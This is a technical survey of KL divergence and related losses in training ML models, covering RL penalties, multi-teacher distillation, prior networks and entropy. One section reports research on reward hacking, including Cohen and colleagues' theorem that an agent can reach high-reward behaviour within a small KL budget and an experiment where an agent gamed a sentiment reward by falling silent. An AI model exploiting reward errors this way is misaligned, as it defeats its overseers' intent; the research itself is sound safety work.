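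In their simulated tasks with many steps, the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less than whether the penalty compared the actions two policies take in each situation or the situations they end up in. In a task that involved giving insulin to simulated patients, the policy trained with the usual action-by-action KL penalty scored −73.4 (in thousands), slightly worse than the reference policy's −72.6. With a KL penalty on the combination of situations and actions, the score was −48.9, and with the chi-squared version it was −47.6. Small changes in each dose had added up to very different blood sugar levels. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they differ for agents that take many steps.

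In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the KL penalty altogether. They note that some recent training recipes with rule-based rewards have dropped it because it slows learning. Their method penalises large gradients instead, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, because they think reward errors often form such peaks. It beat a KL penalty in their experiments. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise and a smooth true reward, neither of which fits text well, and they acknowledge that it does not rule out a broad, flat region where the reward is wrong.

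### A reference model that only imitates

All of these results assume that staying near the reference model is safe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, because what people trust is the behaviour of certain humans, and the reference model only imitates it.

Pretraining makes KL(humans||reference) small, and the penalty keeps KL(model||reference) small. Together they still don't bound KL(model||humans), because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. For example, if the reference occasionally does something humans never do, and the model is identical to the reference, then the penalty is zero but KL(model||humans) is infinite.

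Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator, Solomonoff induction, which assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about how the humans behave, with more weight for shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the data so far, there is another that makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. If the second program is k bits longer, its weight is at least 2^(−k) times that of the first, and no data can change that ratio before the event. After the event, an agent can follow the high-reward behaviour for the rest of its life with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about k bits (69 nats for k = 100).

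The number of extra bits is small when the reward and the new event are both simple to describe. More training data hardly helps, because it only makes the simplest events no longer new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A tight enough limit on KL over the agent's whole lifetime would still block the behaviour. Replacing KL with total variation distance would make things worse, because only actions that maximise the reward would become more likely, even if the reference imitated the humans perfectly.

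Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to any real language model. To see whether part of the argument carries over, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral-8x7B as both the reference model and the student. The agent's reward was an automatic classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. They gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation and built the network so that it could not exceed that budget.

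The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent switched to silence early and stayed silent, but with 10 nats it did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time, and to those of the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations (e^10 is about 22,000) would have a teacher repeatedly answer a student with silence. The agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its KL budget suggests.

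In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the silences were at least as frequent, although the KL divergence per token was lower. The average per token can therefore be low even when the agent makes one high-KL switch to unwanted behaviour and then continues it for a long time with little further divergence. The experiment supports the claim that simple behaviours can be amplified with little KL divergence. It does not test the claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward, and the agent was far too weak to search for the strategies the theorem concerns.

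Their proposed remedy is a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. The remaining probability goes to requests for human help. If the true description of the humans is among the plausible hypotheses, this reference never gives an action more probability than the humans would. Any model within b nats of the reference is therefore within b nats of the humans, a guarantee that ordinary imitation does not provide. The requests for help become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a language model.

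## Training on targets that disagree: uncertainty estimates and several teachers

Developers sometimes train one model to match several distributions at once. Two specialist teachers may score the same answer differently, or people may give different labels to near-identical pictures. The model can't match every target, so it learns an average of them, and the direction of the KL divergence determines which average. Forward and reverse KL therefore have different optima even for a model that can represent any distribution, whereas with a single target they share an optimum if the model can represent that target.

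### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Let p₁, ..., pₙ be the targets, with positive weights wᵢ that sum to 1. Their arithmetic average is

a(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(y).

Their geometric average multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result to sum to one:

g(y) = (1/Z) × p₁(y)^w₁ × ... × pₙ(y)^wₙ.

For the forward KL, write out the weighted sum of divergences, then add and subtract log a(y):

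Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ||q) = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ||a) + KL(a||q).

The last term appears because averaging over each pᵢ and then over the weights is the same as averaging over a. The first term on the right doesn't depend on q, so the best model is q = a.

For the reverse KL, every average is over the model's own outputs, so the logarithms of the targets simply add up:

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(q||pᵢ) = E_q[log q(y) − Σᵢ wᵢ log pᵢ(y)] = KL(q||g) − log Z.

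Z doesn't depend on the model either, so the best model is q = g.

*Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) describes both identities as classical. Statisticians call the two averages the linear and the logarithmic opinion pool, and use them to combine expert forecasts. *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* derived both pools from the two directions of KL. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves the same two results but swaps the names "forward" and "reverse".

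Ortega (2024), in *And, Or, and the Two KL Projections*, reads the arithmetic average as "or" and the geometric average as "and". The first is right if exactly one of the targets is true and the weights are the chances of each. The second treats the targets as constraints that must all hold together. Suppose two teachers disagree about the best answer but both find a third one acceptable:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
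|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 0.800 | 0.001 | 0.199 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.001 | 0.800 | 0.199 |
| Arithmetic average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Geometric average | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

A model trained with reverse KL on two teachers learns a compromise between them, although the term "mode-seeking" might suggest that it would copy one and ignore the other. The compromise, the geometric average of the two teachers, gives an average reverse KL of 1.36 nats, while copying teacher 1 gives 2.67.

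The slogan is more accurate if the trainer first averages the teachers' probabilities and then minimises the reverse KL from that single mixture. Copying teacher 1 now gives a loss of 0.55 nats, lower than the 0.78 for the compromise. So a description such as "reverse KL from two teachers" is incomplete unless it specifies whether the averaging happens before or after the divergence is computed.

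### Prior networks

The difference between the averages first mattered in practice for image classifiers. If a classifier gives "cat" and "dog" 50% each, the picture may be one that people would argue about too, which is data uncertainty. Or it may be unlike anything in the training set, which is knowledge uncertainty. Several separately trained networks (an ensemble) can tell these apart:

total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction

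data uncertainty = average entropy of the individual predictions

knowledge uncertainty = total uncertainty − data uncertainty

If two networks both answer 50–50 between "cat" and "dog", the total uncertainty is 0.69 nats, all of it data uncertainty. If one is 99% sure of "cat" and the other is 99% sure of "dog", the total is still 0.69 nats, but 0.64 of that is knowledge uncertainty.

Running many networks is expensive. A prior network is a single network that imitates an ensemble by outputting a distribution over possible predictions. It usually outputs the parameters α₁, ..., α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, whose density at a probability vector (π₁, ..., π_K) is proportional to

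π₁^(α₁−1) × ... × π_K^(α_K−1).

The average prediction for class c is α_c divided by the sum of all the parameters. That sum, called the precision, measures how tightly the distribution clusters. With three classes, (101, 1, 1) means near-certainty that the image belongs to class 1, while (34, 34, 34) means near-certainty that the three classes are equally likely. Under the flat distribution (1, 1, 1), every prediction is equally plausible. Parameters well below 1 put most of the probability in the corners, as if the image clearly belonged to one class but the network could not determine which.

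Prior networks originally used the forward KL. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, argue that this was the wrong direction. Their argument starts from the targets, which the trainer has to make up because the training data contain one class label per image and no Dirichlet distributions. For an image with label c, the target has a parameter of 101 for class c and 1 for each other class. For images from outside the task, the target is flat.

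When a group of near-identical images carries each of three labels a third of the time, the network has three incompatible targets for what is effectively one input. Forward KL trains it to fit their arithmetic average, a mixture with a peak in each corner. A single Dirichlet can't have three separate tall peaks inside the triangle, and because forward KL is zero-avoiding, the best fit spreads out towards all the corners with very low precision.

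Under reverse KL, the network has to fit the geometric average. Multiplying Dirichlet densities adds their exponents, so the geometric average is another Dirichlet, whose parameters are the arithmetic averages of the targets' parameters. Here they are (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), with a single peak in the middle. Working out both optima gives these uncertainties:

| | Ambiguous image, forward KL | Ambiguous image, reverse KL | Unfamiliar image, flat target |
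|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three parameters | 0.22 | 34.3 | 1 |
| Total uncertainty, in nats | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Data uncertainty | 0.44 | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| Knowledge uncertainty | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

With forward KL, a familiar but ambiguous image ends up with more knowledge uncertainty than an unfamiliar one, which is backwards.

Malinin and Gales found the same thing in a synthetic test with three heavily overlapping clusters, one per class, surrounded by a thin shell of unfamiliar training points. The network trained with forward KL had higher knowledge uncertainty along the boundaries between classes than outside the clusters, and its data uncertainty was the same everywhere inside the clusters. The network trained with reverse KL had the highest data uncertainty where the classes overlapped, and its knowledge uncertainty was low inside the clusters and high outside.

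They then trained each image classifier five times from different random starting points. The test sets were handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photos in 10, 100 or 200 classes (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet).

| Error rate, % | Ordinary network | Prior network, forward KL | Prior network, reverse KL | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
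| SVHN | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 | – | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 41.7 | – | 40.3 | 36.9 |

Malinin and Gales give no forward KL results for the two datasets with the most classes, where they describe that loss as difficult to train with. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because on CIFAR-10 the forward KL runs used a learning rate 100 times higher. They also left out the extra cross-entropy loss that the original prior networks used to keep their accuracy up. Still, a near-doubling of the error is large, and it's in the direction the theory predicts.

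The gains in spotting unfamiliar images were smaller. Malinin and Gales measured how often an unfamiliar image gets a higher knowledge uncertainty than a familiar one, where guessing would score 50%. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, reverse KL scored 98.2% on house numbers and 95.7% on both of the other test sets. Forward KL scored about the same on house numbers (97.8%) but lower on the other two (91.6% and 92.4%). When a reverse KL network was trained on CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, it scored only 57.8%, compared with 76.5% for the ensemble. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the classifier and the choice of unfamiliar training images rather than to the loss.

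The last experiment tested adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Malinin and Gales trained prior networks to give attacked images the right class but a wide Dirichlet, so that the high uncertainty would expose the attack. They then attacked the networks with full knowledge of the defence. On CIFAR-10, after 1,000 optimisation steps, the rate of attacks that changed the answer and escaped detection was 0.25, compared with the maximum of 0.5 for the other defences. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller.

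Malinin and Gales attribute the trouble with forward KL to training on class labels instead of samples from the right Dirichlet. They consider forward KL a sensible loss if those samples or the right parameters are available for every input.

Later work complicated that caveat. An ensemble does provide such samples, since each member's prediction is one. But in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) could not get forward KL training to begin to converge with 1,000 image classes or with a translation vocabulary of 40,000. The least likely classes produced the largest gradients, so training concentrated on them. Ryabinin and colleagues then summarised the ensemble's predictions for each input as a single Dirichlet and minimised the reverse KL from that, which worked on both tasks. The reverse KL helped because it was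 easier to optimise. Averaging can't explain the benefit, since each input had only one target.

### Whether the uncertainty means anything

A deeper objection is that a reverse KL prior network's confidence reflects a number the trainer chose. In the three-class example, the network's Dirichlet parameters always sum to 103 because every target's parameters do. A Bayesian observer who started with a flat Dirichlet would arrive at the same distribution after seeing 100 labels in those proportions. The trained network is therefore as confident as someone who has seen 100 labels, whether its training set had a thousand images or a billion.

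*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a wide class of related methods. Knowledge uncertainty should shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but in the paper's experiments it stayed almost constant while accuracy improved. The data uncertainty also depends on the target parameter the trainer chooses. If the parameter for the labelled class were 11 instead of 101, the data uncertainty of the ambiguous image would fall from 1.09 to 1.03, even though the labels would be just as random.

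The problem may not be specific to KL. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) points out that class labels are samples from the class probabilities, but nobody can observe samples from the beliefs a learner should hold. With one common loss, a learner that estimates a coin's bias does best by claiming complete certainty, however few tosses it has seen. The follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), concludes that no loss seems to reward honest reporting of knowledge uncertainty the way cross-entropy rewards honest probabilities.

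Shen and colleagues think these networks are better described as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which can work well without measuring uncertainty correctly. To remedy this, they train several models on random subsets of the data and distil them into one network with forward KL, which Malinin and Gales had recommended for this situation. The method was among the best in Shen and colleagues' tests, but it requires training all those models. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that even as detectors, prior networks depend on how well the unfamiliar images in training represent the ones they are given later.

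Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, got much worse detection results. Their prior network scored 54.4 on a precision-recall measure when distinguishing CIFAR-10 photos from house numbers, while three rival methods scored between 80 and 83. None of the four reliably detected strong adversarial attacks. The 2019 results used a different measure and a special training scheme for attacks, so these results don't cleanly refute them. Kopetzki and colleagues describe their prior network as the reverse KL version, but the formula in their appendix is the forward KL.

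### Several teachers for one language model

Developers now distil several specialist models into one student, so the same averages arise for language models. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) study a student that is trained in each round with a randomly chosen teacher and prompts from that teacher's field. A teacher's weight on a prompt is the fraction of that prompt's appearances that are paired with that teacher. The student minimises forward KL on the teacher's text in the off-policy version, and reverse KL on its own text in the on-policy version.

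They prove that the targets over whole responses are the arithmetic and geometric averages. They also give learning algorithms whose average divergence from these targets shrinks roughly as (log T)/T over T rounds. But the basic bounds are proportional to the number of possible responses, which is 10^500 for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so the description of the targets is more useful than the convergence rates.

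Two cases with equal weights show what each average does to an expert's knowledge. Answer A is correct.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Uniform teacher | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Arithmetic average of these two | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Geometric average of these two | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Misleading teacher | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 |
| Arithmetic average of expert and misleading teacher | 0.49 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
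| Geometric average of expert and misleading teacher | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

A uniform teacher multiplies every answer by the same factor, which cancels when the geometric average is rescaled. Its only remaining effect is to lower the power on the expert's probabilities, which flattens them somewhat. The arithmetic average instead halves the expert's probabilities and adds 1/6 to every answer. In this example, the geometric average gives the right answer more probability than the arithmetic average only if the expert gives it more than 2/3. The two averages are equal at 2/3, and below that the arithmetic average gives it slightly more. With ten answers and a weight of 0.9 for the expert, Di and colleagues put the threshold at 0.76.

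When one teacher is misleading, the ranking reverses. Arithmetic averaging always gives the right answer a probability of at least the expert's weight times the probability the expert assigns to it. The geometric average has no such minimum, because it averages log-probabilities, which can be arbitrarily negative. Di and colleagues prove that a misleading teacher with any positive weight can therefore push the right answer's probability arbitrarily close to zero.

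In a single choice between two answers, another teacher can cancel out a confident expert only if its probabilities are extreme. If the expert has a weight of 0.9 and is 99% sure, the other teacher must give the right answer a probability of about 10^(−18) to bring the average down to 50%. Such ratios are common for whole responses, because twenty tokens that are each eight times less likely than the alternatives are enough to produce one. A competent teacher with a different writing style could therefore suppress a correct response because of its style rather than its content. Di and colleagues suggest this as one reason why distillation from a stronger but very different teacher sometimes fails. They mention two remedies from other groups' experiments, which are clipping extreme log-ratios and first fine-tuning the student on text generated by the teacher.

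### Wrong beginnings in long responses

A uniform teacher can also do damage when responses are long. In an example by Di and colleagues, every token is either *a* or *b*, and the correct first token is *a*. The expert teacher, which has a weight of 0.9, picks *a* first with probability 0.99. If the first token is *a*, the expert picks *a* at every later position with the same probability. If the first token is *b*, it picks all later tokens at random. The uniform teacher always picks at random.

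For whole responses, the geometric average raises the expert's probabilities to the power 0.9 and rescales them. This keeps their ranking, so the most likely response is still all a's. But it increases the share of unlikely responses, and nearly every response with a wrong start is very unlikely on its own. There are 2^(H−1) responses of length H with a wrong start, and their combined weight grows faster with length than that of the responses with a correct start.

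| Length of response | 1 | 40 | 68 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct first token, geometric | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Probability of a correct first token, arithmetic | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The expert's preference for the correct first token never changes. Di and colleagues prove that the reversal can occur no matter how small the uniform teacher's weight is, if the response is long enough. They suggest that this may explain the instability other researchers have seen in on-policy distillation with long responses.

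That explanation is doubtful for the usual implementation. The reversal occurs only if the first token gets credit for everything that can follow it, and most implementations drop that part of the gradient. *Distill What You Trust* (2026), for example, takes a geometric average of its teachers' next-token probabilities and holds the prefixes fixed in each update. A student that matched that average at every position would get the first token right 98% of the time, regardless of sequence length. The long-horizon theorem applies to the exact sequence-level loss, so the observed instability probably has another cause.

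The arithmetic average weights each teacher's next-token probabilities by the chance that this teacher wrote the text so far. Once a few tokens make it clear which teacher that was, the student mostly continues as that teacher would. In the geometric average, every teacher keeps its original weight up to the last token.

Many multi-teacher methods avoid the conflict by assigning each prompt to a single teacher. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines the multi-teacher setting this way. With one teacher per prompt, both averages equal that teacher's distribution. Any remaining conflict comes from the student using the same parameters for all prompts.

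### The reference model as one more teacher

Di and colleagues suggest treating the student's starting model as an additional teacher. This is exact if the loss includes a KL penalty. Minimising

w KL(q||teacher) + (1 − w) KL(q||reference)

gives the geometric average of the teacher and the reference. The tilted distribution from reward training has the same form, with exp(r/β) in place of the teacher. Without a penalty, the reference doesn't appear in the loss at all and only affects where training starts, so the comparison is looser there.

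The two cases above also arise with a reference model. When the reference is confident and the new teacher is vague, the geometric average keeps more of what the reference had learned. Di and colleagues propose this as a reason why on-policy distillation causes less forgetting. When the teacher is right about something to which the reference gives almost no probability, the reference is the misleading teacher, and the penalty preserves its mistake too. Suppose the teacher gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.99 and the reference gives it one in a million. With equal weights, the student's optimum gives that answer a probability of about 1%, whereas the arithmetic average gives it about 50%.

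*Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) describes the reference as "a shared baseline, not an additional teacher". Its method rewards the student for text that the teacher finds more likely than the reference does, multiplies this reward by λ, and subtracts a KL penalty. The optimum is proportional to

teacher^λ × reference^(1−λ).

For λ between 0 and 1, this is the same geometric average. At λ = 1 the reference drops out, and the method is ordinary on-policy distillation. Above 1 the reference's exponent is negative, so the student moves past the teacher, away from where it started. With λ = 2, an answer that has a probability of 50% under the reference and 90% under the teacher would get 98.8%, even if it is not the better answer.

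## Toy models and entropy measurements: when reverse KL is mode-seeking and when it is not

Most explanations of why reverse KL should be mode-seeking use the example of fitting a single Gaussian (bell curve) to a target with two peaks. Suppose the target is a mixture of two Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1. One is centred at −4 and has 60% of the probability, and the other is centred at 4 and has 40%. The model is a single Gaussian with an adjustable mean and width.

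| Fitted Gaussian | Mean | Standard deviation | Forward KL, in nats | Reverse KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | −0.8 | 4.04 | 0.72 | 2.11 |
| Left peak only | −4 | 1 | 12.1 | 0.51 |
| Right peak only | 4 | 1 | 18.5 | 0.92 |

Forward KL training produces the wide Gaussian, which has the same mean and variance as the target. It puts 37% of its probability between −2 and 2, where the target has only 2%. Reverse KL training produces a Gaussian on the left peak, or on the right peak if training starts close to it, because the right peak is a local minimum.

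If a model can only copy one of several non-overlapping components, the formula for omitted probability gives it a reverse KL of log(1/w), where w is the weight of the component it copies. The best choice is therefore the heaviest component, as *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, points out. Minka notes that this need not be the tallest peak. *CoDMD* adds that reverse KL never penalises missing modes, which is a little too strong, since the table shows a small penalty of 0.51 nats for missing the right-hand peak.

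Minka also considers a plateau of 100 identical Gaussians in a row. He writes that the best single Gaussian is only as wide as one of them, which is true of the more extreme zero-forcing divergences in the family he studies but not of reverse KL. If the Gaussians are one standard deviation apart, a copy of one of them has a reverse KL of 3.2 nats, while a Gaussian 17 times as wide has about 0.4. The entropy term in the loss favours spreading out wherever the target is flat. Reverse KL only leaves out a second peak if the target's density drops low enough between the peaks.

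### Models that can have several peaks

A language model's next-token distribution, unlike a bell curve, has a separate score for every token, so it can give two unrelated tokens 50% each. Papers on language models often apply the bell-curve picture unchanged. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), for example, describes reverse KL as concentrating the student on a single mode of the teacher.

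GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ran both cases side by side. Their Gaussian model behaved as in the table. They then used a categorical model, which has a free probability for each point on a grid, and it recovered both peaks under either loss within 400 steps. They conclude that the usual intuition holds only if the lowest divergence the model can reach is above zero. (Their main argument, about reward training, is that the target itself often has just one peak.)

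Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, made the same point about distillation, and they also supplied a proof. If a student can set the score of each token freely, the derivatives of the two losses with respect to the score of token j are

forward KL: q_j − p_j

reverse KL: q_j × [log(q_j/p_j) − KL(q||p)].

Training stops when these are zero for every token. For the forward KL, that means q = p. For the reverse KL, log(q_j/p_j) has to be the same for every token, so q is a constant multiple of p, and since both sum to one, they are equal. Neither loss has local minima where training could get stuck. In toy experiments with targets of various shapes, students trained with either loss matched the target after 200 to 250 epochs (passes over the data). Wu and colleagues conclude that neither mode-seeking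 nor its forward KL counterpart, mean-seeking, appears in distillation of language models.

That conclusion is broader than the proof. The proof describes where training eventually ends up, but Wu and colleagues trained their own language models for 10 or 20 epochs. How long reverse KL takes to get there depends heavily on where the student starts. If the teacher gives two answers equally often and the student starts out giving the second one 1% of the time, reverse KL takes 3.6 times as long as forward KL to raise that to 25%, using plain gradient descent in small steps. If the student starts at one in 10,000, reverse KL takes about 70 times as long as forward KL. A student that would eventually recover a mode can therefore still be missing it at the end of a realistic training run.

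The proof also assumes unlimited capacity, because it treats the scores at each position as if they could be set independently. A real student uses the same parameters for all positions, so improving one prediction can worsen another. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the equivalence requires enough capacity and exact optimisation, conditions that distillation into a much smaller model rarely meets.

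### Head first or tail first

If the two losses lead to the same final distribution, they differ in how the student gets there. Wu and colleagues found that early in training, forward KL fits the head of the distribution (the teacher's most likely tokens) and reverse KL fits the tail (the least likely ones). The first step of a small example shows the same pattern. The student starts by giving four tokens equal probability, and the last two columns show how each loss changes the tokens' scores, leaving out a step size common to both.

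| | Teacher | Student at the start | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | +0.45 | +0.47 |
| Token 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.05 | +0.16 |
| Token 3 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Token 4 | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.59 |

Forward KL makes its largest change to the most likely token, while reverse KL makes its largest change to the least likely one. But this depends on the student starting with too much probability in the tail. If it starts with too little, the factor q_j makes reverse KL's correction tiny. That probably explains why *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence* describes reverse KL as concentrating on the teacher's dominant modes.

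Wu and colleagues used their finding to build an adaptive loss. At each position, they define the head as the smallest set of tokens that together hold at least half of the teacher's probability, and the tail as the rest. They sum the absolute differences between the teacher's and student's probabilities over each part, then weight forward KL in proportion to the head's total and reverse KL in proportion to the tail's. They distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into one with 120 million parameters, using 14,000 human-written instructions and answers. On their largest test set, the scores for word overlap with the reference answers were 19.27 for forward KL, 19.35 for reverse KL, 20.37 for an equal mixture and 21.97 for the adaptive loss. Swapping the two weights gave a worse result than the equal mixture, which supports their pairing of forward KL with the head and reverse KL with the tail.

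They also asked GPT-4 to rate how varied five answers to the same question were. Students trained with reverse KL averaged 5.30 out of 10, compared with 5.23 for forward KL. This shows no loss of variety from reverse KL, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one automatic judge and only covers question answering.

### A student with more contexts than it can fit

A better toy model for language would let the student's distribution have several peaks in any one context but prevent it from matching the teacher in every context. Zucchet and Linderman propose one, which they hope will replace the Gaussian picture. It has a vocabulary of 64 tokens and, by default, 2,048 contexts, each represented by a fixed random list of 128 numbers. For each context, the teacher has its own random distribution with a perplexity between 1 and 16. (Perplexity is the exponential of the entropy and can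 be read as an effective number of options.) The student multiplies the context's 128 numbers by a matrix of weights and applies a softmax. It has about 8,300 parameters, but specifying the teacher's distributions takes about 129,000 numbers, so the student can't match them all.

Zucchet and Linderman trained the model for 40,000 steps, with five random seeds per setting. Every step used all the contexts, so the results reflect only the divergence, not the source of the text.

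The forward and reverse KL have similar gradients when the student q is close enough to the teacher p. In the reverse KL's gradient, E_q[log(q/p) ∇log q], the factor log(q/p) is approximately 1 − p/q if q/p is close to 1. The 1 contributes nothing on average, which leaves the forward gradient, −E_p[∇log q]. The approximation requires q/p to be close to 1 for every token, which is much stricter than requiring a small divergence. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.001, the student gives it 0.00001, and the other tokens have the same relative probabilities under both. Both divergences are below 0.004 nats, yet the forward KL raises that token's score 21 times as strongly as the reverse KL does.

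### Why forward KL raises entropy

For a student that can't match its teacher, Zucchet and Linderman prove an exact result about the forward KL. Once training has converged,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL,

averaged over the training contexts. The proof considers one particular change to the student, which is to multiply all of its scores by a common factor. This makes every prediction sharper or flatter, and any model with an adjustable final layer can do it. At a minimum of the loss, a small change of this kind must have no effect. Working out the derivative, this means that the student's average score is the same whether the tokens come from the teacher or from the student. The average of −log q is then also the same in both cases. With the teacher's tokens, that average is the cross-entropy, and with the student's own tokens it is the student's entropy.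 The two are therefore equal, and the cross-entropy is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL.

The same rule holds for the wide Gaussian in the first example. Its entropy is 2.816 nats, the target's is 2.092, and the forward KL is the difference, 0.724.

Pretraining minimises a forward KL, so a pretrained model's entropy should equal its loss. Zucchet and Linderman tested this on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and on eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion, using about two million tokens per checkpoint. The equality held closely for both families, even though developers usually stop pretraining before it has converged. After supervised fine-tuning, it held on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pretraining text. Fine-tuning lowered the models' entropy overall, which is consistent with the theorem because the fine-tuning data itself has low entropy and the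 theorem only implies that a student's entropy is above its teacher's. It also follows that a pretrained model typically errs by giving too much probability to text that people would not write, rather than by being too sure of the most likely text.

### Why reverse KL lowers entropy, until it doesn't

There is no such rule for the reverse KL. The same argument about sharpening only gives a limit on how uneven the student's log-probabilities can be. What does hold in every context is

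student's entropy = teacher's entropy + excess surprise − reverse KL,

where the excess surprise is how much more the student's tokens surprise the teacher, on average, than the teacher's own tokens do. The student's entropy can come out on either side of the teacher's.

Both outcomes occur even in the smallest possible case, where a student has to give the same prediction in two different contexts. Forward KL leads to the arithmetic average of the two targets and reverse KL to the geometric average, as with two teachers who disagree.

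| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First pair of contexts* | | | | |
| Teacher, context 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Teacher, context 2 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Student, forward KL | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| Student, reverse KL | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| *Second pair of contexts* | | | | |
| Teacher, context 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
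| Teacher, context 2 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Student, forward KL | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Student, reverse KL | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

In the first pair, token A is acceptable in both contexts, so reverse KL concentrates the student on it. The excess surprise is 0.38 nats, less than the reverse KL of 0.45, so the student's entropy is lower than the teacher's. In the second pair, every confident choice is badly wrong half the time, so the student spreads out its probability. The excess surprise is 2.31 nats, more than the reverse KL of 1.57, so the student's entropy is much higher than the teacher's.

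Zucchet and Linderman found the same two regimes in their toy model. Reverse KL lowered entropy when the task was manageable, but raised it when there were too many contexts or the teacher's distributions were too spread out. They prove part of this for teachers that are close to uniform. In that limit the forward KL, the reverse KL and everything between them have the same solution, and the student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by

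(1 − h/n) × (log d − teacher's entropy),

where h is the length of the list of numbers describing a context, n is the number of contexts and d is the size of the vocabulary. With 128 numbers and 2,048 contexts, the student keeps only a sixteenth of the amount by which the teacher's entropy falls short of the maximum.

They also trained on losses between the two extremes. The generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both models with a mixture m = λp + (1 − λ)q:

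λ KL(p||m) + (1 − λ) KL(q||m).

After rescaling, λ near 0 gives the forward KL and λ near 1 gives the reverse KL. Early in training, the student's entropy fell smoothly as λ rose. At convergence, it changed abruptly at a threshold, with students on one side having higher entropy than the teacher and students on the other side having lower entropy. The threshold was closer to reverse KL for harder tasks. Adjusting λ can therefore lower entropy slightly in a short training run, but in a very long run the same adjustment may barely change entropy or change it far too much.

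### On-policy distillation

Students trained by on-policy distillation tend to have low entropy. The usual method trains on the student's own text with reverse KL, so either could be the cause. Zucchet and Linderman separated the two effects by training a small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on maths problems with three larger Qwen3 teachers (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters). For each teacher, they ran all four combinations of forward or reverse KL with teacher-written or student-written text, for a total of twelve runs of 800 steps each.

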